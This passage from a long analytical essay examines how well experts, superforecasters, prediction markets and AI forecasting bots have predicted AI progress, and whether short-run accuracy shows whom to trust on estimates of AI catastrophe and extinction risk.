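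The panellists' reasons are more informative than their scores. Those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new ideas that the others needed. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. He had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Optimists often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said that January that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of them, perhaps within a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. His estimate was off by about two months, though a rival company published first.

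Forecasters elsewhere were no more confident than the panel's optimists. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance to a date between 2025 and 2029. Only 17 people had answered a stricter question from Metaculus (2024). They gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030, with a median of December 2035. That question required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. A paper that mathematicians and AI produced together may not count, so those forecasters could still turn out to be right about their own question.

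Events with a 10% or 20% chance sometimes happen, so one theorem can't show that the experts were unreasonable. But it does fit with their other errors about what AI would be able to do.

### Better than a simple rule?

Forecasts are useful only if they are more accurate than what anyone could produce with little thought. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT's forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither. The median forecasts were more accurate than the typical participant's, but there was only weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule and none that they beat the trend rule.

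The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. They would have been much less useful for AI. Always predicting no change would have missed Olympiad gold and every rise in the benchmark scores.

In the AI Digest's questions, the best forecasting rule depended on the subject. For benchmarks, a forecast of "no change" would have been very inaccurate, and the respondents' median was far better. For public concern, "no change" would have been wrong by about 0.2 percentage points, while the median was wrong by 1.4. For revenue, "no change" would have been the worst forecast, and people who relied on past growth still guessed far too low. Most of the skill in forecasting is therefore knowing beforehand whether a quantity is likely to stay put, keep growing or speed up.

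In a 2023 review of its own forecasts, Metaculus found that its Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Its combined forecast that gives more weight to people with better records scored 0.182. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so both forecasts were only modestly better than guessing.

A critic had called Metaculus's AI forecasts close to chance, based on a smaller set of questions with a score of 0.237. In response, Metaculus's researchers simulated a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction and found that it would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. That is a reasonable defence of the forecasters' calibration, but it also shows that many of their probabilities can't have been close to 0% or 100%, so readers were often left in doubt.

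Metaculus's forecasters did better on 88 questions with numerical answers, such as dates or amounts. Metaculus scored these with a version of the Brier score that averages over every possible threshold. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers.

A separate analysis for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked at a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. About 70% of the final forecasts scored better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. On a logarithmic score where higher is better and an even spread earns zero, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numerical questions. Part of that gap may exist because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which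 is unusual on Metaculus. The comparison still suggests that Metaculus's general record overstates how well its forecasters do on AI.

### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have underestimated some AI trends and overestimated others. The Open Philanthropy analysis found no overall lean across its 69 questions, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. Later results follow much the same pattern. Forecasts were too low on XPT's AI questions, on Cybench and on the virology test, but too high on public concern and on how many beginners with AI would succeed in the laboratory. Company revenue is the big exception, as even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it.

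Forecasters appear to underestimate AI progress partly because, on questions about when AI will do something, their underestimates come to light long before their overestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about thirteen capabilities in its biology study and reported that AI had probably reached two of them earlier than forecast. AI may still reach the other eleven later than forecast.

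On questions with a fixed date, which avoid this bias, XPT's forecasts for three benchmarks were too low, though the experts' forecasts were closer. Of the AI Digest's five benchmark forecasts, two were too low, two were almost exactly right and one was too high. Its smaller errors may mean that forecasters had learned from the surprises since 2022. But its respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, and many had expected fast progress all along, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning.

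Superforecasters expected less change than the specialists in all these cases, which helps explain their results. Their forecasts were less accurate than the specialists' on AI test scores, where change came quickly, but more accurate on carbon capture, hydrogen and the laboratory trial, where it came slowly or not at all. Todd's finding that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than other groups fits this pattern. Their success in the laboratory trial is therefore weak evidence that they understood biology better than the virologists did.

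Raising every forecast of AI's abilities would not reliably correct for these errors, because forecasters also adjust, sometimes too far. After o3's sudden jump on FrontierMath, new respondents to the AI Digest's survey overestimated the final score. An Epoch AI researcher also wrongly expected the best score to pass 50% by the end of 2025, having treated that jump as the start of a trend.

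## Does a good record show whom to trust about catastrophe?

Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial better than virologists did, and AI experts predicted benchmark scores better than superforecasters did. Many people who follow these results care more about how likely AI is to kill a great many people. The groups' forecasts of that differ severalfold, so a forecasting record would be very useful if it showed which group to believe.

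### The long-run forecasts

XPT defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI reducing the population to below 5,000. Hadshar's summary gives the 2022 medians of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel a similar question about an AI-related catastrophe of the same size, again within five years. Panellists gave one answer for a world where AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and another for a world where progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

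| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, XPT superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, XPT AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, XPT superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, XPT AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

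LEAP's experts are a broader group than XPT's AI experts because they include economists and policy specialists. Even so, their forecast for 2100 is about the same as the XPT superforecasters' if AI progress is slow, and close to the XPT experts' if it is rapid. XPT's two groups may have disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve.

A survey after the tournament suggests that this was only part of the disagreement. Among those who answered it, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% and the AI experts' had been 2%. Asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance at 1% and 6%, so the experts still thought extinction six times as likely. Under the same assumption, the figures for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, so some superforecasters apparently thought the danger would come later.

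Participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks in the tournament. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as an AI one. A donor could follow that advice without deciding which group is right about the size of the AI risk, but a government considering strict limits on AI would have to decide, because whether the limits are worth their drawbacks depends on how large the risk is.

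### Accuracy and worry

After 38 of XPT's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared each quarter's estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Trusting only the best short-run forecasters would therefore not help someone decide whether to be worried.

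A modest link between forecasting skill and estimates of risk could have gone unnoticed, though a strong one would probably have shown up. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also affects scores on a few dozen questions, which makes any real link look weaker. For example, if scores had a correlation of 0.5 with skill, and skill had a correlation of 0.3 with low estimates of risk, scores would have a correlation of only about 0.15 with those estimates.

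There is also a reason to expect no link. Karger and colleagues (2025) found that the people in the tournament who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If worried and unworried people expect much the same in the short run, short-run results can't favour either side.

The paper suggests that people look for evidence to confirm their opinions when they are unlikely to be embarrassed, as with forecasts that nobody can check for decades. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the worried people had reasoned well. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans has no reason to predict anything unusual before then.

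The AI Digest's survey gives a similar result for timing. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025 than the people who expected such machines later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The people with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

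This comparison left out most of the people a sceptic would want to see tested, those who doubted that enormous change would come at all. Nine-tenths of the respondents expected such machines by 2040, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. So the survey mainly compared people who expected enormous change soon with people who expected it slightly later.

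People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who put AGI at around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think rising scores show that AGI is getting closer. Both could therefore predict next year's scores perfectly without either having to change his view of when AGI will arrive.

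### Why rare events teach slowly

Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible. One gives a disaster a 0.1% chance and the other gives it 5%. If it doesn't happen, the first had put 99.9% on the right outcome and the second 95%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, says that the odds in favour of the first forecaster should rise by the ratio of those two numbers:

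0.999 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05

An observer who began with even odds should now favour the first forecaster by only 1.05 to 1. Each further independent non-event multiplies the odds by 1.05, so it takes about 60 of them to reach 20 to 1. If 5% is the right forecast each time, the expected number of disasters in 60 cases is three, and the chance of seeing none is about 5%.

One disaster would move the odds by a factor of 50 towards the forecaster who said 5%, outweighing more than 75 non-events. A complacent forecaster can therefore look slightly better every year until a disaster happens.

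The same arithmetic applies to XPT's two groups. The table shows how far the odds would move towards the superforecasters if a forecast event did not happen, and how many separate non-events of that kind it would take to bring the odds to 20 to 1 in their favour.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Shift in odds | Non-events needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 1.003 | 880 |
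| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.11 | 29 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 1.03 | 113 |

As Astral Codex Ten pointed out, even a reader who waited until 2100 would learn very little from the extinction forecasts about whom to trust, because nobody can observe 113 separate centuries. A researcher could score forecasts of catastrophes that did not happen in other fields, such as pandemics and nuclear wars, but this would mostly test whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, and much less whether the forecaster understands AI. Yearly forecasts of AI catastrophe would not be independent tests either, because a forecaster could base them all on the same mistaken theory. AI systems also change, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2027 would be weak evidence about the systems of 2045.

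Scoring also gives forecasters less incentive to be honest about small probabilities. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 70% but says 90% expects a score 0.04 worse than if they had reported honestly. One who believes 0.1% but says 5% expects a score only 0.0024 worse, about a seventeenth as much, despite overstating the risk fiftyfold. A forecaster who wants to alarm or calm the public can therefore misstate a small risk with almost no effect on their expected score.

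Researchers can try to learn faster by asking about earlier events that would make a catastrophe more likely, but the most informative events tend to be rare themselves. In their 2022 proposal for better tournaments, Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would dramatically raise the risk of nuclear extinction but which they put at less than a 0.001% chance. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that killed a few people might have a 1% to 10% chance, but would barely affect the long-run risk. They recommend looking for events between these extremes, which the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees are meant to find.

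*The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that forecasters need conclusive evidence of accuracy before they base policy advice on long-term forecasts. No realistic number of results could provide that evidence for forecasts of extinction, so the standard would rule out using them in policy advice. Officials would still have to decide what to do about AI, and any choice would imply some view of the risk.

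### Why markets do not fill the gap

In most markets, someone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it. That incentive nearly disappears when the payout is decades away. Suppose that in late 2026 a contract costs 90 cents and will pay one dollar at the end of 2050 if AI has caused no catastrophe. A trader who is certain that there will be no catastrophe thinks the price is too low, but buying would earn her only 10 cents in 24 years, less than half a percent a year. A bond paying 4% a year would turn the same 90 cents into about $2.31 in that time.

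The opposite contract, which pays one dollar at the end of 2050 if a catastrophe has happened, would cost 10 cents. It beats the bond only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 26%. Anyone who puts it at 25% or less would therefore do better to buy the bond than either contract. The market price could imply a 10% chance of catastrophe for years while nearly everyone who looked at it believed the chance was 1%. Traders might still buy if they expected to sell at a better price next month, but they would then be betting on other traders' opinions.

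A platform could solve much of this problem by paying interest on the money that traders have staked, but interest wouldn't help with extinction, because nobody can collect winnings after it. A contract that pays if humanity dies out is worthless to its holder. A contract that pays if humanity survives is like an ordinary bond, since both are useful only if the investor is alive. A trader who puts extinction at 30% should therefore pay the same for it as a trader who puts it at 0.1%, so the price wouldn't reflect either trader's estimate.

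### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The idea has a precedent in a newspaper competition that the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined in 1936. Readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest, so they stop judging for themselves which faces are prettiest. Keynes used the example to explain how share prices can move away from what companies are worth. Anyone who uses a forecasting method that copies the competition needs some reason to think that forecasters will try to give true answers.

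In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give that reason with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Then Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the modelling too, so only 500 million is stable.

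Much depends on whether careful work leads people to the same answer, and the XPT's two groups were still far apart on AI after months of argument.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed to come closest to the actual outcomes, and another to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, prizes went to people drawn at random, regardless of accuracy.

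The people predicting the superforecasters did as well as the people predicting the events on the study's main measure of accuracy, but slightly worse on a broader measure that included how uncertain they were. Both groups were more accurate than the group without an incentive.

This is good evidence that the method works over a few weeks. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would be resolved within weeks, so predicting their forecasts was a sensible way to aim at the truth. A panel forecasting extinction in 2100 could not be scored against the outcome so soon.

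In XPT, the participants who predicted others' forecasts best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group, using median estimates for 2100.

| | All superforecasters | Top fifth | All AI experts | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who predict others well are also better forecasters in general, readers should give the lower figures more weight. However, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may just know one another's views.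 The later comparison with XPT's resolved questions also found no sign that more accurate people see less risk.

Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Most participants gave low figures, so anyone who expected others to share a high one scored badly. This would happen even if AI really were very dangerous and most participants had failed to notice.

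A more basic objection is that the method rewards conformity. Suppose an AI expert believes that the chance of extinction is 10% and expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. If the prize goes to whoever comes closest to that median, she should write 0.4%. The 2021 paper discusses a version of this problem, in which a forecaster ignores information that the other team probably lacks, and proposes large teams as the remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams may solve the problem when the information is in an obscure article, but not when everyone has read an argument and most people reject it.

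XPT reduced the pressure to conform by asking participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's. The expert could write 10% for herself and 0.4% for the superforecasters without penalty. But her reward depended on predicting other people, so it gave her little reason to think harder about her own 10%. Organisers can therefore either score people's own long-run forecasts against the group's, which punishes dissent, or leave them unscored and trust people to be careful.

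Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard" and real outcomes the gold standard. They acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. They want researchers to trust the measures only when they prove useful, for example by predicting events that people can check.

### What the 2030 questions could show

XPT's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. A "yes" would move the odds between the two groups by a factor of nine towards the experts, while a "no" would move them by a factor of only 1.09 towards the superforecasters. Even a "yes" would mostly settle a disagreement about timing, since, judging by the survey after the tournament, the experts would still think extinction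 several times as likely as the superforecasters do.

Other questions concern AI's economic effects, including how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of American output comes from software and information services. These are closer than benchmark scores to what people disagree about. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so that question can't show which group forecasts better, though it may still help rank individuals.

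The 2030 results could also show whether forecasting skill lasts. The 38 questions resolved so far covered at most about three years, while the next batch covers about eight. The institute wants to know whether the same people do well over both periods, and whether those who do well over the longer one have different views about extinction. If the rankings change completely, there will be little reason to think that a good record over one year predicts accuracy about 2100. If they stay similar, the case for trusting the best forecasters will be stronger, though 2100 will still be 70 years away.

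Researchers could also use the results to check reciprocal scoring. They already know who best predicted other participants' forecasts in 2022. By comparing those people's own forecasts with what has happened by 2030, they could learn whether a method that worked over four weeks also identifies good forecasters over eight years.

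## Who takes part and who is missing

People volunteer for forecasting tournaments after seeing an advert or getting an email. Tournaments take several hours, and some people give up partway. Those who care a lot about AI are more likely to join, and their views on it may differ from other people's.

### People who volunteer

According to Epoch AI, the AI Digest found its survey respondents mainly through its posts on X and its monthly newsletter, so most of them probably already followed news about AI. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Half expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The respondents included Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular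 top forecaster who came 14th.

The organisers also chose questions that suited these participants. They wanted to track the kind of future described in *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, and about half of the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research.

To recruit experts for XPT, FRI wrote to university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts independently assessed their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI warned that the 80 experts it chose were not representative of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with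 11% of the superforecasters.

Of the experts, 51% dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results thought this might help explain why the experts were more worried. Superforecasters are used to forecasting in their evenings, but academics who spend months on an unusual tournament may be more open than most to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. This is a guess, but FRI could test it by giving participants in the next tournament a personality questionnaire.

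Some participants complained about the other forecasters. One believed that the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and said that only about a third of their team joined the discussion. Another had seen one forecaster give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and someone else predict that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Others had better experiences, especially in the later stages. A few absurd answers hardly change a median, so they have little effect on XPT's figures. The claim that some people were wrongly counted as superforecasters is more serious, because it would weaken every comparison between superforecasters and experts, but it rests on a few online comments.

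Effective altruists may also have influenced people who never went to one of their meetups. FRI's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, most from effective altruists, and four of the seven were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that many others were reluctant to give estimates above the highest well-known figures for fear of looking even more extreme.

Anyone can join Metaculus, but few people forecast regularly. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on current affairs, only 54 of the 1,130 participants answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The median forecast on a famous question about general AI may combine nearly 2,000 opinions, but only nine people answered the question about OpenAI's weapons rating. Less is known about users' jobs or their beliefs about AI. They may resemble the volunteers of the Good Judgment Project, who were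 mostly American men with postgraduate training.

Outsiders know even less about the people who trade on prediction markets. Polymarket's traders use pseudonyms, so anyone can see what an account has bet but usually not who owns it. One trader who stakes $10,000 can also move a price further than a hundred people who stake $20 each. Supporters of prediction markets approve of this because well-informed people have reason to bet more, but rich people can also bet more without knowing anything special.

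### What selection does to a median

Suppose researchers invite 1,000 AI specialists to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. If they all answered, 300 would say 10% and 700 would say 1%, so the median would be 1%. But the worried specialists find the subject more important, so 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers receive 90 answers of 10% and 70 of 1%, and publish a median of 10%, even though every answer is honest and nobody has changed their mind.

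The average would have risen only from 3.7% to 6.1%. A few outliers have little effect on a median, but it can jump when a group is split into two camps and one is more likely to reply.

A crowd's bias matters much less when someone can check its forecasts. The AI Digest's respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone, yet they guessed too high on public concern and too low on revenue. Readers can see these errors without knowing who the respondents were, and if they find that a crowd always guesses too high, they can lower its next forecast accordingly.

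Nobody can correct the same respondents' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, because no event has shown how far off they are. Weighting respondents by their short-run accuracy would not obviously help either, since XPT's most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The fact that three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance is therefore mainly evidence of what the AI Digest's readers think.

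### Paying people to take part

FRI tried to reach beyond volunteers when it set up LEAP. It listed the most cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff at leading AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, then invited them, paid those who took part and tied some rewards to accuracy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, paid experts $100 an hour to spend five to ten hours on a survey about the American economy.

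The table shows how many people each study approached and how many completed at least one survey. The LEAP figures come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and leave out experts who joined because a colleague recommended them.

| Group | Approached | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, experts | 4,013 | 280 | 7% |
| LEAP, superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |
| Economic survey, experts | 4,866 | 147 | 3% |
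| Economic survey, superforecasters | 54 | 38 | 70% |
| Economic survey, general public | 1,395 | 401 | 29% |

Superforecasters usually accept invitations to forecast, while experts nearly always refuse, even when offered money. A hundred dollars an hour may be too little to attract a famous economist. After checking qualifications, Karger and colleagues kept 69 economists, two of them from their list of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates. Compared with everyone on their lists, the participants were younger and less experienced, had fewer papers in the best journals, and were more likely to be men and to be European. Only 35% were from North America, although the forecasts were about American growth and employment.

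Both teams tried to correct for this by reweighting answers, as opinion pollsters do. People with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to end up on LEAP's panel. They made up 14% of the people invited but 28% of respondents, so each was given a weight of about half. FRI defined such ties broadly, to include anyone who worked on AI safety. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so their answers counted for more. Neither adjustment changed LEAP's results much.

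Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' forecasts to adjust for experience and continent. This made the forecasts of economic growth slightly more cautious. It made the forecasts of how many people would be in the labour force more extreme, by moderate to large amounts, though the changes were well within the economists' own uncertainty.

Weighting can correct only for traits that researchers have measured, and it assumes that people who reply think like similar people who don't. Fewer than 30 of LEAP's experts work at a top laboratory. If the employees who know most about unreleased models are too busy to reply, or can't discuss them, giving more weight to their colleagues' answers won't supply the missing knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists selection bias among the known weaknesses of expert surveys and presents LEAP's repeated questioning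 as a way around some of those weaknesses. Questioning the same people again makes it easier to see whether opinions have changed, but a panel that was biased at the start will probably stay biased.

Weighting also can't add people the researchers never thought to invite. FRI chose people policymakers would be likely to consult. Its weighted panel is 78% male, and 62% live in North America. The public sample is entirely American. Chinese workers or Indian officials who read the panel's forecasts are therefore reading other people's opinions about their future.

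The people Rosenberg finds missing are those who expect AI to transform the world economy within a few years or decades. On average, the economists gave a "rapid" scenario for 2030 a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year, and the AI experts' was 5.3%. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues cite, give roughly even odds to "explosive" growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Some of the survey's AI experts expected growth above 10% a year, but the median doesn't show how high their forecasts were.

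It is hard to tell whether this school is missing or just small. LEAP's industry staff made much the same forecasts as its academics, and giving laboratory employees more weight changed little, which suggests that most experts expect slower change. The company leaders who expect faster change are few, and FRI mostly invited their staff instead. Recruiting more believers in transformation, as Rosenberg plans, would improve the comparison between schools but worsen the overall median, which would then depend on how many believers FRI chose to add. FRI could avoid this problem by reporting the added believers as a separate group.

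### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems also make scored forecasts, and nobody has to persuade them to take part. In early 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecasting on 297 questions, and outsiders had built 111 of the bots. Metaculus compares the ten best bots with ten professionals, who answer a subset of the same questions. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 9 to 20 points per question. For the last of those rounds, Metaculus calculated that such a lead would arise by chance about once in 100,000 times if the bots were equally good.

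The lead then fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026, and Wilson reported a near-tie for the summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous round.

AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. In the spring, people came first and second and a bot came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called this a statistical dead heat, since luck matters a lot in a contest of about fifty questions. On 20 August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) counted AI systems in five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, with one in the lead. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring. The summer Cup ended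 in September with AI systems first and second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the Cup before.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs its own comparison, ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That means the data could not show a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

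Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024 and now compares AI systems with them on different questions, using a statistical adjustment. FRI acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do best in teams that revise as news arrives.

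These are good objections to ForecastBench, but they don't explain Metaculus's results, because people and bots on Metaculus answer the same questions at the same time. Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence for its side, but that lead had almost disappeared by the end of the summer.

Good Judgment's strongest argument is that AI systems may be copying market prices. On ForecastBench's market questions, they have access to the current price, and the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the prices, and none demonstrably did better. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched but didn't beat the market on the American central bank's interest-rate decisions. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily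 on market prices. Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters gave a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. Compared with a forecast of 92%, though, saying 100% improved the Brier score by only 0.0064, and a wrong forecast of 100% would have received the worst possible score.

In LEAP's fifth wave, superforecasters' median date for AI winning on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many of them thought the win would mean little, because many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data is a great advantage, and because FRI tests so many systems so often that one could eventually win by luck.

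### More forecasters or more copies

AI forecasters could fill some of the gaps that people leave. They can forecast on a question that only nine people would answer, update the forecast every day and explain it at length. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets forecasts from experts, Metaculus's users and three AI forecasting companies side by side, along with the AI systems' reasons, so that readers can see where the forecasts differ.

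A hundred bots do not provide a hundred independent opinions, however. In a survey of people who had built bots for Metaculus, 34 of 39 had used one of the leading models of the day, and only a few companies make those. Suppose that forecasters are equally accurate individually, that the variance of each one's error is σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If n of them average their forecasts, the variance of the average's error is

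σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average forecast of ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 has an error variance of 0.28σ². For 274 bots whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 0.80σ². The correlations are invented, but 274 is the number of bots in Metaculus's summer round. As a team, those bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did, though the weaker bots would have lowered the team's score whatever the correlation.

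People's forecasts also increasingly depend on AI. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If most members of an expert panel consult the same few models, the panel will start to repeat those models' mistakes. The models in turn rely on market prices that people set, so if bots did most of the trading, they would increasingly copy one another.

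The companies that make the leading models also have a stake in forecasts about AI. xAI and Google DeepMind both have systems near the top of ForecastBench, and each decides what its model learns about the dangers of AI. A company might prefer a low estimate of catastrophe to discourage regulation, or a high one to make its products seem powerful. Even without a conscious motive, ordinary decisions about which documents to train on or how cautious a model should sound could have the same effect. A bias about interest rates would soon lower a model's scores, but a bias about catastrophe in 2050 would not show up in any score for decades. The same is true of the opinions of the AI Digest's readers.

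No one has shown that a company has slanted its model's forecasts in this way. Comparing models from several companies, as FRI's dashboard of catastrophe forecasts does, is a partial safeguard, because the companies train on much of the same text and share many interests. Another partial safeguard is to use models that anyone can download and retrain. Mantic, an AI forecasting company, retrained an open model from OpenAI until it matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro on past Metaculus questions. OpenAI still chose what the model first learned, but it can't alter Mantic's copy.

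## Do people change their minds?

Adding more forecasters, whether people or AI systems, will not improve the debate about AI risk if the people in it never revise their views. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts argued for four months, with prizes for persuasion, yet Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Karger and colleagues note that the participants' continued disagreement would be puzzling if they had reasoned like ideal statisticians, and attribute it to people's habit of looking for confirmation when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. But even ideal statisticians can stay far apart if they start far apart. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and a worried researcher at 10%, and both accept that a new argument doubles the odds of catastrophe. The sceptic moves to 0.2% and the researcher to about 18%. Both have responded equally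 to the argument, but the gap in percentage points has nearly doubled.

Some readers and participants suggested simpler explanations for XPT's results. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for AI risk and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also covering a dozen other topics. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that he had nearly forgotten that intelligent people could think AI was mostly hype, and had come unprepared to argue with them. Another participant reported that the discussion tailed off. FRI ran a second study to test whether better conditions would produce more agreement.

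### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

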